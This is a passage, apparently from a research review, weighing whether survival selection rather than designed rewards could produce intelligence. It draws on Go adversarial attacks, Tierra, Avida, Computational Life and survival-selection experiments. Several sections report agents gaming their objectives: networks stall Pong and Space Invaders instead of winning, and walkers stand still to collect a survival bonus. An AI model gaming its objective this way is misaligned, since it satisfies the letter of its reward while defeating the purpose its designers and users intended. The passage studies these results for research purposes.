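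Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions that showed the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

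This is strong evidence that self-play can leave large gaps in skill, even within one game. It is weaker evidence that a survival drive would close them. Predators, parasites and rivals test an animal for weaknesses in many ways, but the benefit comes from the variety of opponents, and an engineer can supply that without making anything mortal. Natural selection also leaves lasting blind spots. Reed warblers keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown much bigger than they are, despite a very long history of losing their own young to cuckoos. A mortal Go program might well have kept its trouble with rings too, if its opponents rarely exploited it.

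### "Reward is enough" and its critics

Some of the researchers behind these programs think reward could produce much more than skill at games. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as helping an agent maximise reward by acting in its environment.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is food, or less hunger. To get enough nuts, it must recognise good ones, control its body well enough to gather them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about the hiding places so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. Memory and deception need no separate rewards, because both help the squirrel get food. The other example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. It has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones and handle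 them without breaking them. It would also benefit from understanding speech, which might warn it of a coming mess, and from persuading children to make less of one.

The robot matters more here than the squirrel because its reward for clean kitchens didn't evolve to help it survive or reproduce. A squirrel's hunger exists because hungry squirrels left more descendants, so a defender of the survival argument could cite the squirrel too. *Reward is enough* gives a more extreme example, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. If that is right, even a trivial goal could make almost any skill worth learning in a rich enough world, and step 3 of the survival argument could no longer treat survival as special.

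An ability that would help an agent earn a reward won't necessarily appear when we train the agent on that reward. A robot could tidy one shelf badly and never find anything better. *Reward is enough*, which course slides from McGill University call a thought experiment, gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. That amount matters, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first neurons to us.

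In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the data scientist Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence so vague as to be almost meaningless. He says it rests on repeated observations that successful behaviour is consistent with reward, rather than on specific evidence that reward produced it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, similarly denies that maximising reward explains perception, knowledge, language or imitation. Roitblat is right that a hypothesis predicts very little if it can redescribe any successful behaviour as reward-seeking. But his objection applies equally to explanations based on survival. It is just as easy to say after the fact that memory, language and deception all help an agent stay alive, and just as hard to predict which of them will appear. His criticism also does not refute the specific case of AlphaGo Zero,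 where a simple reward did produce knowledge that its designers lacked.

In an essay also titled *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes objects to using one reward for everything. He considers a young bird learning to sing. A signal about how good the song sounded is useful for training the part of the brain that controls singing, but if the same signal trained the rest of the brain, a good note would reinforce whatever else the bird was doing at the time. He also argues that if reward directly trained our perception, we would learn to see what we want to be true, so perception needs a signal about accuracy.

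This objection is about how to build a learner, not whether anything has to survive, and it is compatible with designed training. AlphaGo Zero already used two training signals: search probabilities trained its choice of moves, and the game's final result trained its evaluations of positions. In Byrnes's account, the brain needs several training signals in the right places, and he expects engineers to be able to provide them.

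In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue that reward should have several components, which an agent keeps separate instead of adding them up in advance into a single number. Adding them up can rule out a balanced option. Suppose a delivery robot has three options. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. Whatever weights the designer gives speed and safety, as long as they sum to 1, the compromise totals 4 and one of the extremes totals at least 5, so the robot will never choose the compromise. The designer could reward the lower of the two scores instead, but would have to know beforehand that balance mattered, and could not easily change the trade-off later.

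Animals have a similar problem with hunger, thirst and danger, whose relative importance changes by the hour. All three could be judged by whether the animal survives, but that is again a single number, and it gives very little information until the animal dies. Vamplew and colleagues also consider a single-number reward too risky for general AI because it could lead to unsafe or unethical behaviour. They propose a richer designed reward instead, so like Byrnes they keep the basic approach.

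Together, the critics show that "reward is enough" is underspecified and that one crude reward signal probably would not work in practice, but none of them shows that a survival drive is what is missing.

### From games to an "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton have since proposed a way to supply much of what Go training lacks. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train language models. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that the two want agents to adapt continually over months or years and to use world models, which are internal simulations that predict the results of actions. MuZero's learned predictions were a small version of such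 a model.

Silver and Sutton propose replacing short episodes with long streams of experience, but they keep designed goals. They want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world rather than from a person's opinion of an agent's answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate. The user would still choose the overall goal, such as getting fitter, and the assistant would learn which measurements matter for that goal without needing a drive to survive.

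Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which he has said aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In a statement that NVIDIA published, he says researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans already know, and that the harder problem is to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves. The planned "superlearner" would begin with elementary motor skills and work up to intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it would have no pre-training. They work for Sequoia, which co-led the company's first funding round.

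The company's publicity cites evolution as a precedent. EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* points out that life had no earlier intelligence to imitate and learned "with survival as the feedback". Ineffable also intends its system to learn without imitation, but with feedback from reinforcement learning. The system would maximise a reward set by the people training it, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The plan is therefore close to a direct bet against the selection claim, although the person behind it agrees that imitating humans is not enough.

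Its biggest uncertainty may be the world the agent learns in. NVIDIA describes highly complex simulated environments, which avoid the cost and danger of making millions of mistakes in the real world. Sutton, who has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, is more sceptical of simulators. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep revising its approximations. If they are right, an agent could master every problem in its simulated world and still be unprepared for ours. This would be the same limitation the Go programs have, on a much larger scale, and making the agent mortal would not remove it.

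So far Ineffable has attracted investors but shown no results. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, and Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) noted that it had no established commercial product at the time. In June it announced that Google Cloud would supply computing power. By September it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind, but Kahn reported no trained system or experimental result. The best evidence for its approach is still the work on games that Silver did before he founded it.

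A superlearner that mastered many unfamiliar kinds of task would refute the selection claim. Failure would be harder to interpret, because it could result from too little computation, a poor simulator or a badly chosen reward. Researchers could attribute it to the lack of a survival drive only if they showed that adding one made the same system succeed.

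## Self-replicating computer programs

Ineffable Intelligence plans to give its system a reward but no stake in its own survival. Other researchers have tried the reverse, filling a computer's memory with self-copying programs and setting them no other task. These experiments are the most direct tests of the selection claim, because the programs persist or vanish without anyone scoring them. Evolution in these experiments has produced things that nobody designed, such as parasites. But none of the experiments below came near general intelligence, and the most impressive result depended on bonuses that people chose.

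### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that Ray built for self-copying programs. Like Channon, he wanted selection without a score, which he thought required the programs to copy themselves. He expected freely evolving programs to find ways of exploiting one another that people would not have thought of.

Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions, each a simple operation such as adding one to a number or jumping to another part of the code. Every program has its own block of this memory and its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running. A program can read and execute code anywhere in memory, including in other programs' blocks, but it can't overwrite those blocks.

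Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, himself. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and reserves a new block of that length. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and splits off the copy, which gets its own processor. The cycle takes a little over 800 steps. Because the program copies itself, a mutation can change how it copies. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, the simulator copies the Atari-playing self-replicators, so mutations cannot change how they are copied.

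Mutations come from several sources. Tierra flips random bits throughout the memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It flips bits more often during copying, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contain a copying error. Processors also sometimes carry out an instruction wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one.

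The memory fills up after about 400,000 steps, when it holds roughly 375 programs. From then on, a routine called the reaper makes room by removing the program at the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and errors move a program forward, so faulty programs tend to die young, but the others eventually die too. "Without the reaper, the creatures would live forever," Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, and there would be no room for new ones. Even here, Ray made some of the rules of selection, since he decided that errors should shorten a program's life.

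### Parasites, defences and cheats

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. One kind can arise from a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and the end of the whole program with 1110. If a mutation changes 1100 to 1110, the program treats the middle of its code as its end. It calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those into its offspring, which therefore lack the copying code.

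Such an offspring can't reproduce alone. But when it searches for copying code and finds none of its own, the search continues into nearby memory. If a complete program is close enough, the parasite runs that program's copying code to copy itself. The host can still use its own code, and is harmed only by having a faster competitor.

When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find copying code. Their failed searches counted as errors, which moved them to the front of the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predator and prey populations can.

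In some runs, hosts of length 79 evolved resistance and dominated for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. One parasite of length 51 could overcome this resistance, but 14 others of the same length that Ray tested could not. Some programs of length 80, called "hyper-parasites", exploited parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on produced hyper-parasites.

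Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving communities of close relatives. Programs of length 61 then took over. They could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Eventually cheats of length 27 invaded by sitting between two neighbours and capturing control as it passed between them.

Nobody had specified any of this, so Ray was right that selection without a score can be inventive. Parasites also helped to preserve variety. Ray started one community with programs of 20 different lengths and switched off mutation. After 30 million steps, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 remained after 35 million steps, including the parasite's. But all these inventions were ways of getting copied in a small memory.

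### When shorter programs win

The parasites, the social programs and the cheats were all shorter than the ancestor. Copying a long program takes more steps than copying a short one, so if every program gets the same amount of processing time, one with half as many instructions can leave roughly twice as many copies. Extra instructions for an ability that doesn't help with copying then reduce the number of copies a program can leave.

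The strength of this pressure depended on a setting that Ray controlled. Tierra gives each program a number of steps per turn proportional to *L*ᵖ, where *L* is its length. If *p* is 0, all programs get the same number of steps and short ones have the advantage. If *p* is 1, a program twice as long gets twice as many steps, so length itself gives no advantage. If *p* is greater than 1, long programs have the advantage. Ray studied the ecology of hosts and parasites in detail only under settings that favoured short programs.

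His longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion steps, used the neutral setting. Programs stayed between 80 and 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Communities of programs about 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within one or two million steps. Two of these communities died out soon after their most common program length rose from around 400 to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably because copying errors had become too frequent. At Tierra's error rates, a copy of a 1,000-instruction program would contain between 0.4 and 1 flipped bits on average, not counting other kinds of mutation.

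When Ray favoured long programs, they usually grew to a plateau in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run they passed 23,000. So replicators don't always become shorter. However, longer programs aren't necessarily more capable, since programs rewarded for length needn't do anything useful with the extra instructions.

### Avida's bonuses for logic

Avida, a later system in the same tradition, rewarded programs for doing things besides copying themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution produces complicated abilities. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. There was room for only 3,600 programs, so each new one replaced its parent or a neighbour.

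A program could earn extra processing time by reading 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performs logic by itself. It outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else, so it turns 1100 and 1010 into 0111. A program has to build every other function out of nands. The hardest, EQU, outputs 1 wherever the two inputs match, so it turns the same inputs into 1001. Building it takes at least five nands.

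Lenski and colleagues doubled the bonus for each extra nand that a function requires:

| Fewest nands needed | Functions | Processing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

A program can earn each bonus once in its life, and the bonuses multiply. A program that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much processing time as one of the same length that performs none.

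EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then withheld the bonuses for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 different combinations with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, so no particular simpler function was essential. But when only EQU earned a bonus, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations produced an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a bonus. They produced more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster.

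One lineage shows why the smaller bonuses mattered. Its first program to perform EQU was 60 instructions long, and 35 of those were necessary for EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that had already been earning bonuses. But the mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that earlier mutation in the program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU.

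People designed these bonuses. They chose to reward logic functions and graded them by difficulty, which provided steps toward EQU, the function that interested them. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU damaged other functions or slowed reproduction, so it would have been harmful without the reward for EQU. The best result for self-replicating programs therefore relied on designed rewards, which are inadequate according to the survival argument.

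The bonuses resemble food in one way, since extra processing time helps a program only by letting it reproduce sooner. A defender might therefore argue that they are no more a designed reward than sugar is for a bacterium that can digest it. But the designers arranged the bonuses in order of difficulty, which nobody did with the sugars. A defender who accepts that arrangement can hardly object to designed rewards in general. As with AlphaGo Zero, the designers set the goal and the system found its own ways to reach it, since the populations arrived at EQU by many different routes.

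We also cannot tell from the experiment whether self-copying was useful, because Lenski and colleagues did not compare their populations with an ordinary evolutionary search that scores programs on the same nine functions and copies the best ones.

### Replicators from random code

In both Tierra and Avida, people wrote the first replicator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a pool with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Their main programming language has ten instructions, which move two pointers along the code, change or copy a byte, or repeat a loop. Most other byte values do nothing.

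In each round, or epoch, the computer picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end, and runs the result as a single program of 128 bytes. It then separates the two halves and returns them to the pool. Instructions and data share the same bytes, so a running program can overwrite both itself and its partner. The number of programs never changes, and there is no fitness function.

At first this mostly shuffles bytes around. But sometimes it produces a short loop that copies bytes from its own half into the other half. If the loop copies all of itself, the partner becomes a copier too, and their descendants can overwrite the rest of the pool. One replicator that emerged copied itself in reverse order, but the copies were identical to the original because it was a palindrome.

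To detect takeovers, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues introduced a measure called high-order entropy. It is the number of bits of information per byte, calculated from how often each byte value occurs, minus the number of bits per byte that remain after compression. Random bytes score about 8 − 8 = 0, because compression can't shrink them. If the pool instead contains only copies of one program that uses 16 byte values equally often, the frequencies give 4 bits per byte, but the pool compresses to almost nothing, so it scores nearly 4.

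Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used several controls to investigate where they came from:

- When they stopped the runs after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover. This suggests that the initial random code rarely contained a replicator that could spread.
- When they added one handwritten replicator at the start, 22% of runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. That is often long enough, then, but most lone replicators vanish before they spread, because other programs can overwrite them.
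- When they removed mutation and fixed the pattern of pairings in advance, about 50% of the long runs had a takeover. Random mutation is therefore unnecessary.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicators appeared in billions of executions, although handwritten ones often took over quickly. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, while the first replicators to arise in other languages were much shorter.

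Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, challenge part of this explanation, although Versari and Agüera y Arcas worked on both papers. They developed a test that recognises an individual replicator, so they did not have to wait for replicators to take over the pool. In a version of the original pool, they tested an average of about 5 million programs before finding the first replicator. Generating programs completely at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when each byte had a one-half chance of being an instruction. Also making it easier for the pointers to start in the right places cut this to 94,000.

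That last change relied on knowing what a replicator requires. Still, the results suggest that interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find replicators. Interaction matters once a replicator exists, because it can't spread without interacting with other programs. Supporting the selection claim requires evidence that replicators then become more capable.

### Does complexity keep growing?

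High-order entropy can't settle this, because it rises when a pool fills with copies, whatever the copies can do. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw better replicators replace some earlier ones. In a simulation of the Z80, a real processor, the early replicators formed a mixed community, which was then replaced by sturdier replicators that used the processor's block-copying instructions. In an experiment with the programming language Forth, a replicator that copied whole programs built on an earlier one that copied a single byte.

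In other systems, simple replicators had the advantage. On the 8080, another real processor, the replicators seemed always to consist of the same two bytes repeated, and none with a loop appeared. In another Forth experiment, replicators changed over time but remained broadly similar, and very short ones tended to be especially stable. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also describe Coreworld, a system from about 1990 in which copiers of just two instructions often took over. When Coreworld's researchers added a more complex replicator, it eventually went extinct because of mutations from its own copying.

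Gregor and Besse write in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) that evolution in Tierra also "eventually peters out", and that researchers have looked ever since for a system in which complexity grows without limit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think their replicators may be only the beginning, but they say it is an open question how much complexity can arise.

Knierim and colleagues tested one possible driver of such growth. Complex organisms evolve by building on simpler ones, so they asked whether replicators also form from pieces that earlier copying had put together. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces with too long a history of joins. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under tight limits, but they could no longer take over. At least in this system, then, a first replicator can form without building on earlier pieces. The experiment did not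 measure whether replicators become more complex over a long run. Knierim and colleagues also doubt that joining pairs of programs is a good model of how organisms recombine their genes, and they consider finding a better one an open problem.

The rules of these worlds might also limit what evolves in them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the rules for running programs in *Computational Life* are fixed, whereas the "norms" in the mathematician Nils Barricelli's much earlier experiments define the rules of interaction themselves. But fixed rules can't be the whole problem, because intelligent life evolved under fixed laws of chemistry. Ray argued that instructions like Tierra's can in principle perform any computation, so they should be able to support any level of complexity. Selection also has to favour that complexity, though,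 and where programs have little to do except copy themselves, it mostly favours better copying.

### A world made of neural networks

Gregor and Besse, who were at DeepMind, proposed giving evolution better materials than machine instructions. Their world would consist of elements that each contain a small neural network and can link up to form larger brains and bodies. It would have no objective and no built-in operation for reproducing an organism. Any group of elements that could propagate itself would persist.

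Ideally, each element would also learn during its life. Gregor and Besse describe the kind of learning they have in mind with the equation

*hₜ*, *Wₜ* = *F*(*hₜ*₋₁, *Wₜ*₋₁, *xₜ*, *v*)

Here *h* is the network's current activity, *W* is the strength of its connections, *x* is its input, and *v* is a set of numbers that control how the network learns. At each moment *t*, the rule *F* updates both the activity and the connections. An element could pass *v* to its offspring with small changes but give them random connections. The offspring would inherit their parent's way of learning but not what it had learned, much as children do. Selection could favour values of *v* that produce good learners.

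The version Gregor and Besse built does not do this, because they did not yet have a suitable general learning rule. It is a grid of up to 160,000 small networks. Each network's connections stay fixed for life, and mutations occur only when a network copies itself into an empty neighbouring cell. Networks get energy by converting chemicals, and they die if their energy runs too low or they reach a maximum age. If fewer than 10% of the cells are alive, the simulation adds new networks with random connections.

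Different species of network often coexisted for long periods. Some moved chemicals around, creating dense and sparse regions that suited different species. Gregor and Besse expect a single objective to destroy this kind of variety, though the variety itself is still far from intelligence.

They also tried a version in which elements needed no energy and could not die. An element that collected energy could copy its connections onto others that had less, and energy collecting spread through the population. Variants could still disappear when others overwrote them. Selection through copying can therefore produce useful behaviour even when individuals cannot die, which makes it harder to attribute that behaviour to a struggle to survive.

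Gregor and Besse write that these elements "learn" to collect energy, but the change was in the population, and no single network improved with experience. Programs in Tierra likewise inherited their resistance to parasites, and programs in Avida inherited the ability to compute EQU. Programs in *Computational Life* rewrite themselves as they run, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not report any that used this to get better at a task. In Lee's terms, all four experiments have the outer loop of evolution without the inner loop of learning. In Tierra and Avida, learning would also have given programs little advantage. The way to copy a program or compute EQU stays the same from one generation to the next, so a program that inherits the right instructions has nothing to gain by learning them.

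## Selecting for survival instead of giving a reward

The self-copying programs in Tierra had little to do except reproduce, and Avida's designers gave programs extra rewards for doing anything else. Neither system shows whether an agent can learn an ordinary task, such as playing a video game, through survival alone. Two later studies come closer to testing this. Schmidgall and Hays removed the reward from tasks that normally use one and let neural networks copy themselves for as long as they stayed alive. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) instead turned reproductive success into a reward. Both methods produced agents that got better at staying alive. On simple tasks, the two methods have the same objective and differ mainly in how much can be learned from each life.

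### Networks that copy themselves until they die

In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, each organism is a small neural network that occupies one cell in a row. Until it dies, the network works on its task and can copy itself, with mutations, at every time step. Nobody ranks the networks or picks the parents, but a network that dies early has fewer chances to copy itself.

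One of the tasks was CartPole, in which the player keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The player sees the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, an attempt at the standard version ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. When a self-copying network failed, it died. The early networks lived for about 100 steps. Around the 225th network, lifespans jumped to about 1,500 steps, and after that the networks stopped dying.

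Long-lived networks take over because they have more time to copy themselves. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of copying itself at each step, and there is always room for the copy. A network that lives for 100 steps leaves 100 × 0.01 = 1 copy on average, which only replaces it. One that lives for 1,500 steps leaves an average of 15. The shorter-lived network also has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of leaving no copies at all, compared with about one in 3.5 million for the longer-lived one.

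Long life also makes up for bad mutations, because it allows time to make many copies. If 14 of the 15 copies inherit damage that kills them young, the undamaged one can still carry on the lineage. A lineage whose members leave only one copy each shrinks on average once mutation makes some of those copies worse.

These numbers hold only while there is room to spread. If copies can go only into empty cells, then once the row is full, no network can copy itself until another dies. Long-lived networks still do well, because they keep their own cells and fill the ones that others vacate. But when the deaths stop, selection for balancing stops too. A network that balances the pole very well has no advantage over one that barely manages it, since both live indefinitely. Survival keeps driving improvement only if new causes of death keep appearing. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because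 it played against itself and its opponent improved as it did.

CartPole is also an easy task. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested 10,000 very simple networks with random weights and no training. More than 3% solved the task, which means averaging over 195 steps out of a possible 200. At that rate, random guessing would take about 33 tries on average to find a solution, and would almost certainly find one within 225. The comparison is rough, because lasting 1,500 steps is harder than lasting 195 and the two studies used different networks. Still, the CartPole result is better evidence that survival selection can work at all than that it can solve difficult tasks.

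### Staying alive by stalling

The video games are more revealing because the networks could survive in them without playing well. In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth and score when the opponent misses. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. In both games, the survivors learned to keep the game going rather than to win it.

This makes sense given how the networks reproduced. Suppose one network wins a game in 2,000 steps and another drags it out for 20,000. If each has a 1% chance of copying itself at every step and dies when the game ends, the first leaves about 20 copies and the second about 200. Stalling can take skill, since a Pong player who never misses has to track the ball well. But it isn't the skill the games' designers had in mind, and selection favors only skills that prolong the game.

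Agents trained on rewards also stall when the reward is for surviving, so stalling can't be blamed on the lack of a reward. Several standard tasks in which a simulated body learns to walk include a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step in which the body has not fallen over. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) found that the bonus led bodies trained on these tasks to stand still for a thousand time steps. Learning to walk involves many falls, and the bonus discouraged the early ones. The remedy was to subtract the bonus during training.

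A survival bonus can help in other cases. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) used a different training method and compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for keeping a two-legged walker upright. With no bonus, even a basic walking gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, the walker exploited the bonus and neglected the other rewards. A bonus of 1 worked best, even though the bonus didn't count towards the score in the final tests. The result with the larger bonus is a problem for step 3 of the survival argument, that wanting to survive makes every skill worth learning. Where standing still is safe, a strong incentive to survive gives the walker little reason to learn anything else.

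An animal that does nothing in nature starves. Schmidgall and Hays also ran foraging tasks, in which a network couldn't simply wait because organisms had to find food. But they chose what counted as death and what counted as food, and those choices determined what the networks learned. In Pong, for example, selection favours good defence if losing a point kills a network, and favours attack if failing to score for a minute also kills it. An engineer who sets rules like these is doing much the same job as one who writes a reward.

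*A Self-Replication Basis For Designing Complex Agents* (Karimpanal, 2018) shows this especially clearly in a small experiment. The agents were lists of whole numbers, and an agent could copy itself only if it was an unbroken sequence of primes starting from 2. All other agents disappeared. A mutation could add a number to a list or remove one, so 2, 3, 5 could produce 2, 3, 5, 7. The population grew so fast that it overwhelmed the computer before any list got longer than five numbers. When Karimpanal periodically removed the shorter lists, the process found all the primes up to 100 in about a minute.

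These agents lived, copied themselves and died without receiving a score, but the primes did not emerge from a struggle to survive. Karimpanal acknowledges that the rule for copying resembles the fitness function of an ordinary evolutionary search. The difference is that every agent that passes may copy itself, so the rule doesn't favour better agents over adequate ones. This gives the population more freedom to vary, but the designer still decides what passes.

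### Genetic success written as a reward

Abrantes and colleagues think the way to reach human-like AI is to imitate evolution, so they share much of the motivation behind the survival argument. But simulating both evolution and lifetime learning takes a great deal of computation, so they proposed skipping evolution and using reinforcement learning to maximize a reward that directly measures evolutionary success.

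An animal's genes can do well even if the animal doesn't, because its relatives carry many of the same ones. The reward therefore has to count relatives. Every agent carries a genome, which is a list of *N* numbers, and the kinship of two agents is the share of positions at which their genomes match:

*k*(*i*, *j*) = (number of matching genes) / *N*

At each step, a living agent *i* receives the sum of its kinship with every agent that is alive at the next step, itself included:

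*r*(*i*) = Σⱼ *k*(*i*, *j*)

Suppose each genome has 32 genes, and an agent shares 16 of them with one living relative, 8 with another and none with any other agent. Its reward for that step is 1 for itself, 0.5 for the first relative and 0.25 for the second, or 1.75 in total.

When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on. This is the same sum for every later step, with each step counting a little less than the one before:

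*r*(final) = *K*₀ + *γK*₁ + *γ*²*K*₂ + …

Here *K*ₛ is the agent's total kinship with everyone alive *s* steps after its death, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, an identical relative that lived for ever would add 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Computing the full sum directly would mean waiting for ever, so Abrantes and colleagues estimated it from the surviving relatives' expected future rewards.

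They tested the reward in two grid worlds. In both, agents gather food, eat one unit per step, and can attack their neighbours. An agent that kills another gets half of its victim's stored food.

- In the asexual world, five founders each carry a different single gene, and children are exact genetic copies of their one parent. Any two agents are therefore either identical or unrelated.
- In the sexual world, genomes have 32 genes and a child gets half of its genes from each of two parents, so kinship can take any of 33 values from 0 to 1.

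The genes in these worlds only record who is related to whom, and they don't mutate. The neural network that chooses an agent's actions is separate and improves by reinforcement learning. The agents reproduce, but their skill comes from this learning, so this is a study of the goal that evolution is supposed to serve, without evolution as the search method.

In the asexual world, behaviour went through four eras. In the first, agents learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. In the second, they got good enough at finding food to reproduce, which crowded the world with relatives, and violence within families peaked. In the third, they began to spare their kin, and average lifespans peaked. Each agent could see which neighbours were kin, so it only had to learn to use this information. In the fourth, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them,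 so lifespans fell and the population grew.

Such a sacrifice can benefit the family. An agent stops being fertile at age 40 and dies after 50, so an old agent has at most a few steps left to add to its family's count. If it is carrying 20 units of food, its killer gets 10, the same amount a parent gives a newborn. When Abrantes and colleagues prevented the members of one family from attacking each other, that family ended up smaller. Before the fourth era, the same restriction made the family larger.

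Helping genes to survive is therefore a different objective from surviving. These agents learned to die because they were pursuing the success of their genes. An agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it lived, and nothing for its relatives, would have had no reason to offer itself as food. This difference is easy to miss in the survival argument, which goes from replicators that persist to agents that want to stay alive.

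The four eras appeared most cleanly when Abrantes and colleagues used a modified reward that counted the food relatives gathered instead of the number of relatives alive. Food gives quicker feedback, since a family that forages badly takes a while to starve. The original reward led to the same eras less smoothly, with some families falling behind, catching up, and temporarily disrupting the whole world. So even when the goal is genetic success, a designer can speed up learning by rewarding something that leads to it.

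### A comparison with an evolutionary search

Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, a well-known evolutionary search. CMA-ES draws many networks at random from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the networks that scored best. In this comparison, the score was the size of the family. Each method had 20 processors and used the same network. The network was small, with 23,616 adjustable numbers, because CMA-ES becomes very slow on larger networks.

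Reinforcement learning produced larger populations, longer lives and more births than CMA-ES. The CMA-ES families swept diagonally across the map in a line, which harvests food reasonably well without competitors. When Abrantes and colleagues put the best two families from each method into the same world, the reinforcement learners quickly drove the CMA-ES families to extinction.

This is good evidence that reward-trained agents can survive and reproduce better than evolved ones, but only those evolved with CMA-ES. As Abrantes and colleagues point out, CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where the agents' rivals are also improving. It also assigns scores, so it isn't survival selection. A direct test would let mutating networks live and die freely in the same world, then have them compete with the reinforcement learners. In the world with sexual reproduction, the reinforcement learners weren't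 compared even with CMA-ES, because there were too many different genomes for it to handle.

### Survival as a reward of 1 per step

Survival is easy to write as a reward. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it is alive, its total reward is the length of its life, *L*. Under the copying rule above, its expected number of copies is 0.01 × *L*. Both are proportional to *L*, so the policy that earns the most reward on average also leaves the most copies on average.

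CartPole, for example, already rewards survival. The standard reward, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, is 1 for every step until the attempt ends. The current version stops attempts after 500 steps, so a lifespan of 1,500 requires lifting that limit. Apart from that limit, replacing the reward with selection for survival changes the method but not the objective. If a self-copying network learns to balance a pole, we can't credit its success to escaping a designed goal.

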